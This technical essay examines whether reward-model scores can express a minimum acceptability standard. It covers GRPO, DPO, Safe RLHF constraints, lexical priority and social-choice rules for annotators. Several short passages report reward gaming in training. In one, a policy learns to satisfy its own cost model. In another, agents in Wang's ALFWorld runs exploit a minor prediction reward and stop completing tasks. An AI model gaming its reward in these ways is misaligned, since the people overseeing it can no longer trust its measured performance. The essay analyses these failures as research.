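Chen and colleagues also had experts select 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. After training with labels, the model mostly rated the good ones from 7 to 9 and the bad ones from 1 to 3. That is encouraging, but the test left out borderline responses, where a threshold usually fails. In one of the paper's examples, a solution that gives a rectangle's area as 250 instead of 50 has an average rating of 3.13, just outside the bad region. A developer who wants to set a minimum standard could use the total probability of ratings 1 to 3 instead of the average.

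In another test, the researchers moved the boundaries so that 0 to 3 meant bad, 4 and 5 normal, and 6 to 9 good. This changed the label for responses rated 6 from normal to good, but the model ranked responses about as well as before, with the benchmark average changing by 0.1 points.

In the role-play experiments, six experts labeled the data, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. The best model's top-scoring response was bad for about 41% of the 500 test questions. Some of those questions may have had only bad responses to choose from, in which case even a perfect ranking would have put a bad one first.

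### Checking a learned zero

To check whether zero is the right threshold, a developer needs responses that were not used in training, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable by a person. She applies the threshold and counts the unacceptable responses that pass and the acceptable responses that fail. She should report the first count as a share of all unacceptable responses and the second as a share of all acceptable ones, because overall accuracy depends on how common unacceptable responses are.

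In Safe RLHF, 53% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. A judge that called everything safe would be 47% accurate on the starting model's responses and almost 98% accurate on the final model's. If a judge instead catches 90% of harmful responses and passes 90% of safe ones, 11% of the responses it accepts from the starting model are harmful, compared with 0.3% from the final model, even though its threshold is the same.

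The developer also needs separate error rates for different types of prompt. Suppose 10% of all unacceptable responses pass, and a fifth of all unacceptable responses are answers to medical questions. The pass rate could be 42% for the medical answers and 2% for the rest. Arbitrary shifts in scores between prompts would produce this pattern, and no ranking test within prompts would reveal it.

Splitting the data makes each measured pass rate less certain because the samples are smaller. With 100 unacceptable responses of one type, a measured pass rate of 10% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction. It would take about 300 unacceptable responses, with none passing, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

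The verdicts have to come from someone other than the model under test. Pandit and colleagues used their own cost model to score answers to 120 new prompts designed to get around safety training. It classified 106 of their policy's answers as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF policy's. But they had trained their policy against the same cost model, so the policy had learned to write answers that model would classify as safe.

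The test should include many responses that score close to the threshold. If training used labels in their natural proportions, about half the responses near zero should be unacceptable. Meta plotted its reward scores against human ratings on a 7-point scale and found that the average score rose with the rating. *Llama 2* concludes that the scores work for judging single responses. The plot supports comparing responses across prompts, but a rising average doesn't show how many responses at each rating fall on the wrong side of zero.

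If the threshold is too lenient by a similar amount for every type of prompt, the developer can raise it. But if it is too lenient for medical questions and too strict for fiction, moving it to improve one makes the other worse. The developer then needs a separate threshold for each type of prompt, or more labels where the errors are.

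## What selection and training do with a threshold

Suppose a developer has checked that a score of zero from her reward model means "just acceptable". She can still lose that information when she uses the scores, because the usual ways of selecting responses and training policies only compare responses to the same prompt.

### Picking the highest score

A shift c(x) changes every score for a prompt by the same amount, so it can't change which response best-of-N returns. Prompt B's two responses have true qualities of −4 and −5, and best-of-N returns the first however accurate the zero point is.

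Even a rule for when to stop drawing can ignore the level. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions that have a correct answer. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones, the highest of many scores will eventually belong to a wrong answer. Their rule estimates when this happens:

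n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.5 larger, n* is about 7. Adding 10 to every score leaves it at 7. In use, the program doesn't know which answers are correct, so it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If every answer is wrong, it will still treat the better-scoring group as correct.

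### Training with a penalty

Policy training usually maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where the second term is the penalty for leaving the starting policy. As with the transformed rewards, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective with π* shows why this policy is best. It becomes

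β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Adding c(x) to every score for the prompt multiplies the numerator of π* and every term in Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The average reward rises by c(x), but the best policy stays the same. Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two responses that start out equally likely. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the probability for both prompt A, where the scores are 3 and 2, and prompt B, where they are −4 and −5. Both responses to B are unacceptable, but the policy still has to produce one of them.

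DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs, starts from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. With h for the logarithm of π/π₀, as in KTO, the loss is

−log σ(β h(x, chosen) − β h(x, rejected)).

This loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 1%. Training could raise the chosen response's probability to 10% and lower the rejected one's to 0.1%, or lower them to 0.1% and 0.001%. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.49 in both cases. If the pair consists of the false summaries c and d, the first outcome makes the chosen false summary ten times as likely.

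If a developer builds DPO pairs with a reward model whose zero point separates acceptable from unacceptable responses, but records only the winner of each pair, she loses the information about whether either response was acceptable. She can keep some of it by discarding pairs whose winner scores below zero, although the policy then learns nothing from those prompts.

### Four bad responses in a GRPO group

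GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −4, −3, −2 | −3.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
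| −3.53, −3.51, −3.49, −3.47 | −3.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −5, −5, −5, −5 | −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The least bad response in the first group gets the same advantage as the best response in the second. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove the general result as a lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough*. If every reward in a group is the sum of a constant for the problem and a part that varies between responses, the constant shifts the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so it cancels out of every advantage.

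The third row shows that GRPO also removes the size of the differences between rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this problem for right-or-wrong rewards. Multiplying a prompt's rewards to give it more weight has no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. The paper's method multiplies the advantages instead.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the scores are equal, as in the last row, the reward has no effect on the update, whatever the common score is. Whether the four answers are all perfect or all useless, the update depends only on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, if the developer uses one.

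Failed answers in a group rarely all get the same reward if the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every answer is wrong, a minor length reward can determine the advantages, so training may reinforce a wrong answer for being short. Four wrong answers with length bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would get the same advantages as the first three groups in the table.

Wang (2026) found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that this effect can ruin a training run. The experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which an agent earned 10 points for completing a task and none for failing. It also earned a small reward when its predictions of what it would see next improved. In groups where every attempt failed, the differences in reward came mostly from these predictions, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled these small differences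 up to full size.

Reducing the weight of the prediction reward didn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight in a group of failures. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or lower, though the collapsed agents predicted almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to about the level of training without the prediction reward. Removing the division keeps a small reward small, but it doesn't restore the absolute level of reward, because GRPO still subtracts the group mean and the advantages in a group of failures still average zero.

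### Measuring from the threshold

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, subtract the threshold instead of the group mean whenever the mean is lower:

advantage = score − max(threshold, group mean).

With a threshold of zero, the group scoring −5, −4, −3 and −2 gets advantages equal to its scores. The group scoring 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, as it would from ordinary GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Adding 7 to the first group's scores now changes its advantages, so the zero point and any error in it matter again.

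In one experiment, a language model was trained to judge which of two answers was correct. In one example, it preferred the wrong answer to a coding question and received a reward of −1. The mean reward in its group was −1.125, so GRPO gave this failure an advantage of +0.125, while a new formula gave it an advantage of −1. In a typical batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

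The change had a modest effect on accuracy. After training on coding questions, the model's average accuracy was 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, and 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1%. After training on mathematics, its accuracy was lower than GRPO's by a similar amount on mathematics and almost no higher on coding.

Garg and colleagues guarantee that a failed response never gets a positive advantage, but it can still become more likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering some raises others. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, with scores of −2 and −5. Both get negative advantages, but the push against the second is stronger, so on average the first becomes more likely. More generally, if every response the policy could write is below the threshold, the formula subtracts the same constant every time. This doesn't change the average update, so the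 least bad response still becomes more likely on average.

The method helps more when the policy can sometimes write an acceptable response. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves a related result for answers marked right or wrong. If advantages are measured from a fixed reference, a group of answers that all failed produces an update that makes another such group less likely. With four answers per group, a formula called Sign reached 73.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing. With eight, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using small groups that would otherwise be wasted.

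### Uses that depend on the level

A shift in all of a prompt's scores does matter when a program compares them with a fixed number. Suppose a program draws responses until one scores above zero, and returns nothing if none does after 32 draws. If the reward model's scores for prompt A are all shifted down by 7, the program rejects 32 acceptable responses and returns nothing. If its scores for prompt B are all shifted up by 7, the program returns the first response, even though it is unacceptable. To reduce false acceptances, Rho and Lee raised the threshold as the number of draws grew, but this also assumes that zero is the right starting threshold.

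Filtering training data against a fixed score has the same problem. The developer could avoid it by keeping the best response to each prompt, but then she would keep a response of quality −4 to prompt B, even if the reward model scored it correctly.

Shifts also matter when a developer transforms rewards before adding them. In a plain sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, the two shifts add up to one constant per prompt, which cancels in training. With the log-sigmoid transformation, raising the helpfulness score from 2 to 3 adds 0.08 to the reward. If a shift moves those scores to −4 and −3, the same improvement adds 0.97, so helpfulness counts about twelve times as much relative to harmlessness on that prompt.

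Multiplying rewards is riskier, because adding a constant to every score can reverse the ranking. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each response's quality score by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the response differs in meaning from the others in its group. Suppose a common response has a quality of 5 and a diversity of 0.5, and an unusual one has a quality of 4 and a diversity of 1. The products are 2.5 and 4, so the unusual response ranks higher. After subtracting 10 from both quality scores, the products are −2.5 and −6, and the common response ranks higher, because greater diversity makes a negative score more negative.

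The method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, to 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. Since it worked well, the quality scores were presumably positive for most responses. For mathematics problems, Li and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1, which avoids the difficulty.

When tasks vary in length, adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which attempt training favors. Suppose a reward model scores every step an agent takes, and one attempt finishes in 5 steps and another in 20, both averaging −0.2 per step. The totals are −1 and −4, so training favors the shorter attempt. Adding 0.5 to every step changes the totals to 1.5 and 6, so training now favors the longer one. Developers avoid this in ordinary chatbot training by scoring only the finished response. Dai and colleagues, for example, gave the whole reward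 at the last token (a word or part of a word), so the constant was added only once, regardless of the answer's length.

### Adding an abstention to the group

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, so it can favor the best response even when all of them are bad. To provide a fixed reference point, the developer can add a response whose acceptability is known, such as a statement that the policy can't answer, and score it at exactly zero.

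| Scores of the four answers | Their advantages | Advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −4, −3, −2 | −1.28, −0.70, −0.12, 0.47 | 1.63 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.47, 0.12, 0.70, 1.28 | −1.63 |

Training now favors abstaining when all the answers are unacceptable and answering when they are all acceptable. The answer at −2 still gets a positive advantage at first, because it scores above the group's average. As the policy abstains more often, the average rises. In a group with three abstentions and answers at −3 and −2, the mean is −1 and both answers have negative advantages.

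The same thing happens in penalized training. Suppose the starting policy abstains 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between two answers. With β = 1, the best policy abstains 45% of the time on prompt B and less than 0.1% on prompt A.

Fixing the abstention's score at zero works only if the other scores have the right level. If the reward model adds 7 to the scores of both answers to prompt B, they will beat the abstention. The developer could instead let the reward model score the abstention like any other response. The shift then cancels because it applies to the abstention too, so only the gap between answering and abstaining matters. Comparisons can measure that gap if annotators have compared answers with abstentions.

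The policy also has to sample an abstention for GRPO to reinforce it. If it abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain an abstention. A developer could insert one into every group. *EmoGavel* (2026) does something similar when training a model on preferences about emotion. If every output in a group is wrong, it adds the known correct answer with a positive advantage and gives each wrong output an equal negative one. An abstention is easier to supply because it doesn't require knowing the answer, but inserting it could also teach the policy to give up on prompts it might have learned to answer with more attempts.

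### Limiting the average cost

Constrained training uses the zero point more directly. In Safe RLHF, the policy should be as helpful as possible while the cost of its responses stays within a limit. Dai and colleagues first write this as a rule for every response:

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy might write.

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over all prompts and responses instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a safety margin.

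To enforce it, they trained the policy on

R(x, y) − λ C(x, y),

where R is the helpfulness reward and λ is a multiplier that sets the importance of harm. (They also divided by 1 + λ to keep the total on a steady scale.) The multiplier changes during training:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α λ_old (average cost − limit).

The average is a moving average of recent costs, and α controls how quickly λ changes. In the later rounds, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, λ rises to 1.08 and harm counts for more. If the average cost is −5 instead, λ falls to 0.92 and the policy has more freedom to be helpful.

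For any given λ, adding a constant to the costs for one prompt doesn't change the best policy, as with ordinary rewards. The level of the costs affects training only through λ, which is the same for every prompt. So if the cost model adds 7 for one prompt and subtracts 7 for another equally common one, the average stays the same and so does the training. The cost model's zero therefore has to be right only on average, though the constraint limits average harm rather than harm on each prompt.

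Each of these sets of 100 responses meets a limit of −3:

| Costs of 100 responses | Average cost | Responses above zero |
|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 90 at −5 and 10 at 8 | −3.7 | 10 |
| 50 at −12 and 50 at 5 | −3.5 | 50 |

The first set is the worst of the three by this measure, though it is the only one with no harmful responses. A policy can lower its average by making harmless answers more harmless, which doesn't help the people who receive the harmful ones. The developer can also accidentally lower the average by adding easy prompts to the training set.

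One remedy is to average max(C, 0), which counts only costs above zero. The three sets then score 0, 0.8 and 2.5, and very safe responses can't offset harmful ones. But this measure depends on the zero point for each prompt, so it needs a better cost model.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF. Their policy maximizes

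average reward − λ max(average cost − d, 0),

where d is the limit. Their classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, so a very safe response can offset much less than in Safe RLHF. If the average is at most 0.05, for example, no more than 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or higher.

But the penalty still depends on the average, so when the average is within the limit, the penalty is zero and training doesn't discourage the remaining harmful responses. In Safe RLHF, λ shrinks but never reaches zero, so training always penalizes harm to some extent.

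The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the best policy under this objective. That policy must score at least as high on the objective as the best policy that stays within the limit and so incurs no penalty. Therefore, λ times its excess over the limit can't be more than the extra reward it gets. Pandit and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and state that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. But the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max in that range, so λ needs to be at least 2R_max/ε. Their figure would be right for rewards between 0 and R_max.

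The correction matters little in practice, because they chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of using R_max. They write that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on the worst possible response would make training brittle. The certificate therefore covers the average cost of an ideal policy, as measured by the cost model, but not the cost of any particular answer.

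### What constrained training achieved

In Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a large improvement even though the constraint sets no limit on that share. Some of the reduction may have come from the prompts added in later rounds and the retrained cost models rather than from the constraint.

A comparison with fixed weights gives a better idea of what the zero point contributed. Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Because ν is fixed, adding a constant to every cost would not affect these policies. With very low or very high weights, the policy improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the improvements smaller than those from Safe RLHF. This suggests that adjusting λ to the average cost helps, although some of the benefit may come simply from varying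 the weight during training.

For 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues had people compare their policy with one trained by Safe RLHF. On harmlessness, their policy won 677 comparisons, lost 455 and tied 40. They had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

A developer who wants to apply the limit to each response can check the finished text and withhold it if its cost is above zero. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds. Withholding responses by their cost depends on the cost model's zero being right for each prompt, which the constraint on average cost does not require.

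## What kind of minimum standard the data can express

Even a zero point that is right for every prompt doesn't show why annotators reject a response. Suppose an annotator clicks "both unacceptable" for four pairs of responses.

| What the user wants | What she thinks of the responses | What would change her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cover letter | Both are vague, clumsy and too long | Enough improvement of any kind |
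| The dose of a fever medicine for a small child | Both are clear and kind but give a dangerous dose | The right dose |
| A private person's home address | Both reveal it | Only leaving the address out |
| Advice on moving a parent into a care home | One puts the parent's wishes first, the other the family's health, and she can't weigh them against each other | Perhaps nothing, since she might accept either by itself |

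The cover letters fall short of a general standard. The medical answers fail on one attribute, and nothing else about them can make up for it. Revealing the address is forbidden whatever the benefit. The two pieces of advice can't be compared with each other.

The dataset contains the same record for all four pairs. In Rho and Lee's model, a rejection lowers the scores in the same way whatever the annotator's reason. A single score with a threshold suits the cover letters, because a livelier opening can make up for a weak ending, but it suits the other three pairs less well.

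### Minimums that nothing can offset

Suppose the annotator rates accuracy and clarity from 0 to 4 and requires at least 2 on each. The table compares her rule with one that requires an average of at least 2.

| Accuracy | Clarity | Average | Passes on the average | Passes her rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes | No |

The inaccurate response passes because it is clearly written. Changing the weights can't prevent this kind of error. The two responses she rejects average 2.5 on each attribute, so with any positive weights at least one of them gets a higher weighted sum than the response she accepts, which scores 2 on both. Any threshold low enough to accept that response also accepts at least one of the two she rejects.

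A single score can represent her rule if it isn't a weighted sum. The smaller of (accuracy − 2) and (clarity − 2) is 0 for the response she accepts and −1 for the other two, so a threshold at zero works. But this score ranks badly, because a response with 2 for accuracy and 4 for clarity also scores 0 and would tie with the one with two 2s in best-of-N selection. A developer can instead keep the attributes separate, discard any response that misses a minimum, and rank the rest by a weighted sum.

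The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed a separate minimum for each thing a person values when those things have no common unit. His example is someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. She accepts a job if it reaches her minimum for all four, so she never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Several jobs may meet all four minimums, or none may.

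A reward model needs examples that are strong on one attribute and weak on another to learn separate minimums from overall labels. Such examples were probably scarce in HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness ratings nearly always rose and fell together. Labeling each attribute separately is more direct, but each attribute then needs its own zero point. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training that maximizes one objective and treats the others as constraints, with a Bradley-Terry reward model for each objective. A developer using this method would need a separate zero point for every constraint.

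### Rules that always come first

The objection to revealing the address has lexical priority, meaning it is always considered first and other considerations only break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

With finitely many options, one score can represent lexical priority. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, her score for a seat is

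score = 50 × row − column + 1.

Moving back one row adds 50 points and changing columns subtracts at most 49, so the position farther back always scores higher. A developer can give a forbidden/allowed label the same priority over helpfulness. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, subtracting 11 from the score of every forbidden response puts all of them below zero and leaves all the allowed ones at zero or above.

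This works because the label has only two levels and helpfulness has a maximum. If harm instead varies continuously from 0 to 1, and any reduction in harm, however small, outweighs any gain in helpfulness, then no score can represent the preferences. At each level of harm, a helpful response must score higher than an unhelpful one, so each level takes up an interval of scores. These intervals can't overlap, because every response at a lower level of harm must score above every response at a higher one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more levels of harm than fractions, because fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't. Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

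Dean shows in *Utility Maximization 2* that a score exists whenever the options can be put in a list. This includes anything a language model could write, since texts can be listed from shortest to longest.

However, policy training chooses probabilities and maximizes an average score. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that one score then fails even with a handful of possible outcomes. Suppose a useless reply scores 0, an excellent one scores 10 and one that reveals the address scores −M. A policy that always gives the useless reply averages 0. Another policy reveals the address with probability p and otherwise gives the excellent reply, so it averages

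10(1 − p) − Mp,

which is above zero whenever p is less than 10/(10 + M). If M is a million, the second policy wins as long as it reveals the address less than about once in 100,000 replies. A larger penalty reduces the risk that training tolerates, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. Under lexical priority, the useless policy is better at any p above zero.

The continuity assumption fails. It requires that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. When avoiding C has lexical priority, every gamble with any chance of C is worse than B.

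Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a score with two parts is enough. A forbidden outcome gets (−1, 0) and any other gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary score. The policy with the higher average on the first part wins, and the average on the second part breaks ties. The useless policy averages (0, 0). At p = 1%, the other policy averages (−0.01, 9.9), so it loses on the first part.

They acknowledge that objectives which can't be traded off may be less common in practice. Strict priority is also a poor training objective for language models, because they give almost every possible text at least a tiny probability. Two policies would rarely tie on the first objective, so helpfulness would rarely count. A policy that refused everything would beat a useful one if it lowered the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. A limit that tolerates some small risk avoids this. Strict priority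 is easier to apply to finished responses, because a filter can withhold any response in which it detects an address, however helpful the rest is.

### Responses that can't be compared

Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a parent who ranks one option above another only if all her children agree. If two children disagree, she has no ranking of the options. The annotator likewise has no ranking of the two pieces of advice if one rates 3 for the parent's wishes and 1 for the family's health, and the other rates 1 and 3.

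Giving both pieces the same score would record a tie, when the annotator actually can't rank them. If the first piece improves slightly, to 3.2 and 1.2, it should beat anything it was tied with. But it still does worse than the other piece on the family's health, so the annotator can't rank those two. No single score can place the improved version above the original while leaving both unranked against the alternative. Two scores can, if one response counts as better than another only when neither of its scores is lower and at least one is higher.

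An annotator who can't compare two responses may still find both acceptable. If her minimum is 1 on each criterion, both pieces of advice pass. Recording her answer as a rejection of both would lower the scores of two responses she would have let a user read, so the form needs a separate "can't compare" option.

### Whether "acceptable" is itself a comparison

The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that judgments of goodness are comparisons. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. He contrasts goodness with width, which has a true zero. Saying that an electron has no width means more than saying that nothing is narrower.

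If Broome is right, "acceptable" means better than some baseline, such as no response. Ordinary pairwise preferences still aren't enough to show which responses are acceptable, because annotators compare the responses only with each other and not with the baseline. Broome makes the same point about lives. Someone who could rank all possible lives from worst to best still wouldn't know which were worth living, if "worth living" means it is better that the life is lived than not. She would have to compare a world in which the life is lived with one in which it isn't, and the ranking doesn't include that comparison.

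Broome's argument also suggests that an annotation form should name the baseline against which an answer is judged. He thinks that once we know dying at 82 is better than dying younger and worse than dying older, the question of whether it is terrible is almost empty. "Is this answer acceptable?" can be just as unclear. For a sailor far from shore, rough first-aid instructions may be better than nothing but much worse than a nurse's advice. Two annotators could agree on both comparisons and still disagree about whether to label the instructions acceptable.

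On another view, the standard comes from the kind of thing being judged. A summary is supposed to be true to its text, so the false summary c is a bad summary even if every other summary is worse. Turp (2016), in *Goodness*, discusses the philosopher Peter Geach's distinction between this "attributive" use of "good" and a "predicative" one. Broome's account leaves some room for this view. He grants that correctness has an absolute maximum, because a calculation can be perfectly correct, and that no comparison between calculations expresses this. An annotator can therefore judge whether a single response "contains no errors" without a baseline, but seems to need one to judge whether it is "helpful enough".

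### Good enough, and for how long

Simon's account of choice allows for both readings. He imagines a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. An economist would put the boundary at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and keeping the house, which is a comparison with a baseline. A psychologist would put it at her aspiration level, the result she hopes for.

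Satisficing means taking an option because it is good enough. Any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, but Simon replies to this objection that she may have to answer each offer before she sees the next. In that case, her best acceptance price for today is what she can expect to get if she waits. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and she must sell by the third day. On the second day she should accept anything above $15,000, the average offer on the third. On the first day she should hold out for $16,250.

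A program that draws responses one at a time faces the seller's problem, but one that has already drawn 32 can return the best of those that pass.

The seller's boundary falls as her prospects get worse, and Simon expected aspiration levels to behave similarly. They rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find, until something becomes satisfactory. The rising standards on Chatbot Arena fit this pattern. Falling standards would be more dangerous when the judgments are meant to set a minimum standard. If a language model nearly always answers tax questions badly, annotators who see hundreds of its answers may start to call the less bad ones acceptable.

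### Whose threshold counts

Annotators can agree completely about quality and still disagree about what is acceptable. Suppose five annotators all score responses a, b, c and d at 9, 6, 4 and 2, but their thresholds for acceptability are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. They would make the same choice in every comparison, so pairwise preferences would not show that their thresholds differ.

| Response | Quality | Annotators who accept it | Mean rule | Majority | Veto |
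|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| b | 6 | 3 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| c | 4 | 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| d | 2 | 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The mean rule compares the average quality with the average threshold of 4.2. The majority rule accepts a response if most annotators do, and a veto lets any one of them reject it.

If the strictest annotator raises her threshold from 8 to 20, the average rises to 6.6 and the mean rule rejects b as well. The veto rule then rejects every response, while the majority rule gives the same results as before. The mean rule also requires all five annotators to use the same units, which is doubtful given how differently people use rating scales. A veto becomes unreliable with many annotators. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of rejecting a good response by mistake, the response has only a 37%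 chance of passing.

A developer may adopt one of these rules without noticing. For example, training on "good" and "bad" labels and setting the threshold at zero approximates the majority rule.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this problem in general, for groups whose members each have their own preferences and threshold. They consider rules that judge each option by who approves of it, regardless of the other options, and that treat people equally, treat identical options equally and never penalize an option for gaining approval. They show that the only such rules are those that accept an option when at least a fixed share of people approve of it. The majority rule and the veto are both of this kind. The mean rule isn't, because it depends on how far each person's opinion is from her threshold.

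Requiring a fixed share of annotators to approve a response can leave a minority with no protection. Under a majority rule, a response can pass even if it appalls 30% of annotators. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a "disapproval veto core". A group that makes up a share s of the annotators can block a response if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of alternatives, which must make up more than a fraction 1 − s of the available responses. With ten responses, a group of 30% can block one if every member disapproves of it and prefers the same eight others.

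This protects the minority, but it makes acceptability depend on which other responses are available. If we add ten responses that the group finds even worse, its members prefer only eight of the 20 to the one they objected to. They can no longer block it, although neither the response nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on CoVal, a dataset in which annotators ranked four AI responses to each ethical prompt and could flag any as unacceptable. In 175 of 319 cases, at least one response had everyone's approval. In the other 45%, giving each annotator a veto would have left no response to return. In 50 cases, the majority rule accepted at least one response that the veto core would have blocked, and in 52, the veto core accepted at least one that most annotators disapproved of. Since flagging was optional, some of the approval may only mean that annotators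 didn't bother to flag a response they found unacceptable.

CoVal also allowed an annotator to rank a flagged response above an unflagged one. A single score with one threshold cannot represent this combination, but an annotator could reasonably choose it if they thought the flagged response was better written but still forbidden.

### Ballots with a line in them

Political scientists have studied ballots that record both an order and a cut-off. In *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* (Brams and Sanver, 2006), a voter ranks the candidates and draws a line below the last one she approves of. The ballot "a b | c d" means she prefers the candidates in that order and approves of only a and b. Neither the order nor the line can be worked out from the other.

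The three ballots "a b | c", "b | a c" and "c | a b" show why the line between acceptable and unacceptable options matters. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, and two prefer a to c, so a wins both of its pairwise comparisons. But two voters find a unacceptable, and only b has majority approval.

Brams and Sanver propose two rules. Under preference approval voting, if at most one candidate has majority approval, the most approved candidate wins. If several do, the one that a majority prefers to each of the others wins. If the majority preferences among them form a cycle, the most approved candidate in the cycle wins. Under fallback voting, voters rank only the candidates they approve of. The count starts with first choices and adds second choices, then third, until someone has a majority. If several reach a majority together, the one with the most votes wins.

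These nine ballots show how much the rule can matter:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | a b c \| d |
| 3 | b c \| a d |
| 2 | d a c \| b |

All nine voters approve of c, so c wins if only approvals are counted. Preference approval voting elects a, because six voters approve of it and six prefer it to each of b and c. Fallback voting elects b, because seven voters rank it first or second, compared with six for a.

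Brams and Sanver defend passing over c because no voter ranks it first. By the end of his life, the mathematician Condorcet would probably have disagreed. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting*, quote his view that it generally matters more to be sure of electing someone worthy than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. For a chatbot, the choice plausibly depends on how much harm a bad answer could do. A response that everyone accepts is attractive for medical advice, but the majority's favorite may be better for a poem.

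Preference approval voting sets no minimum standard, because an election has to fill a seat and the most approved candidate wins even if hardly anyone approves of her. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) uses a similar ballot but assumes that every voter accepts at least her first choice, so no voter can reject both options in a pair. To add a minimum standard to the voting rule, a developer would return nothing when no response has majority approval. Fallback voting saves annotators the work of ranking responses they reject, but training needs those rankings to make bad answers less bad.

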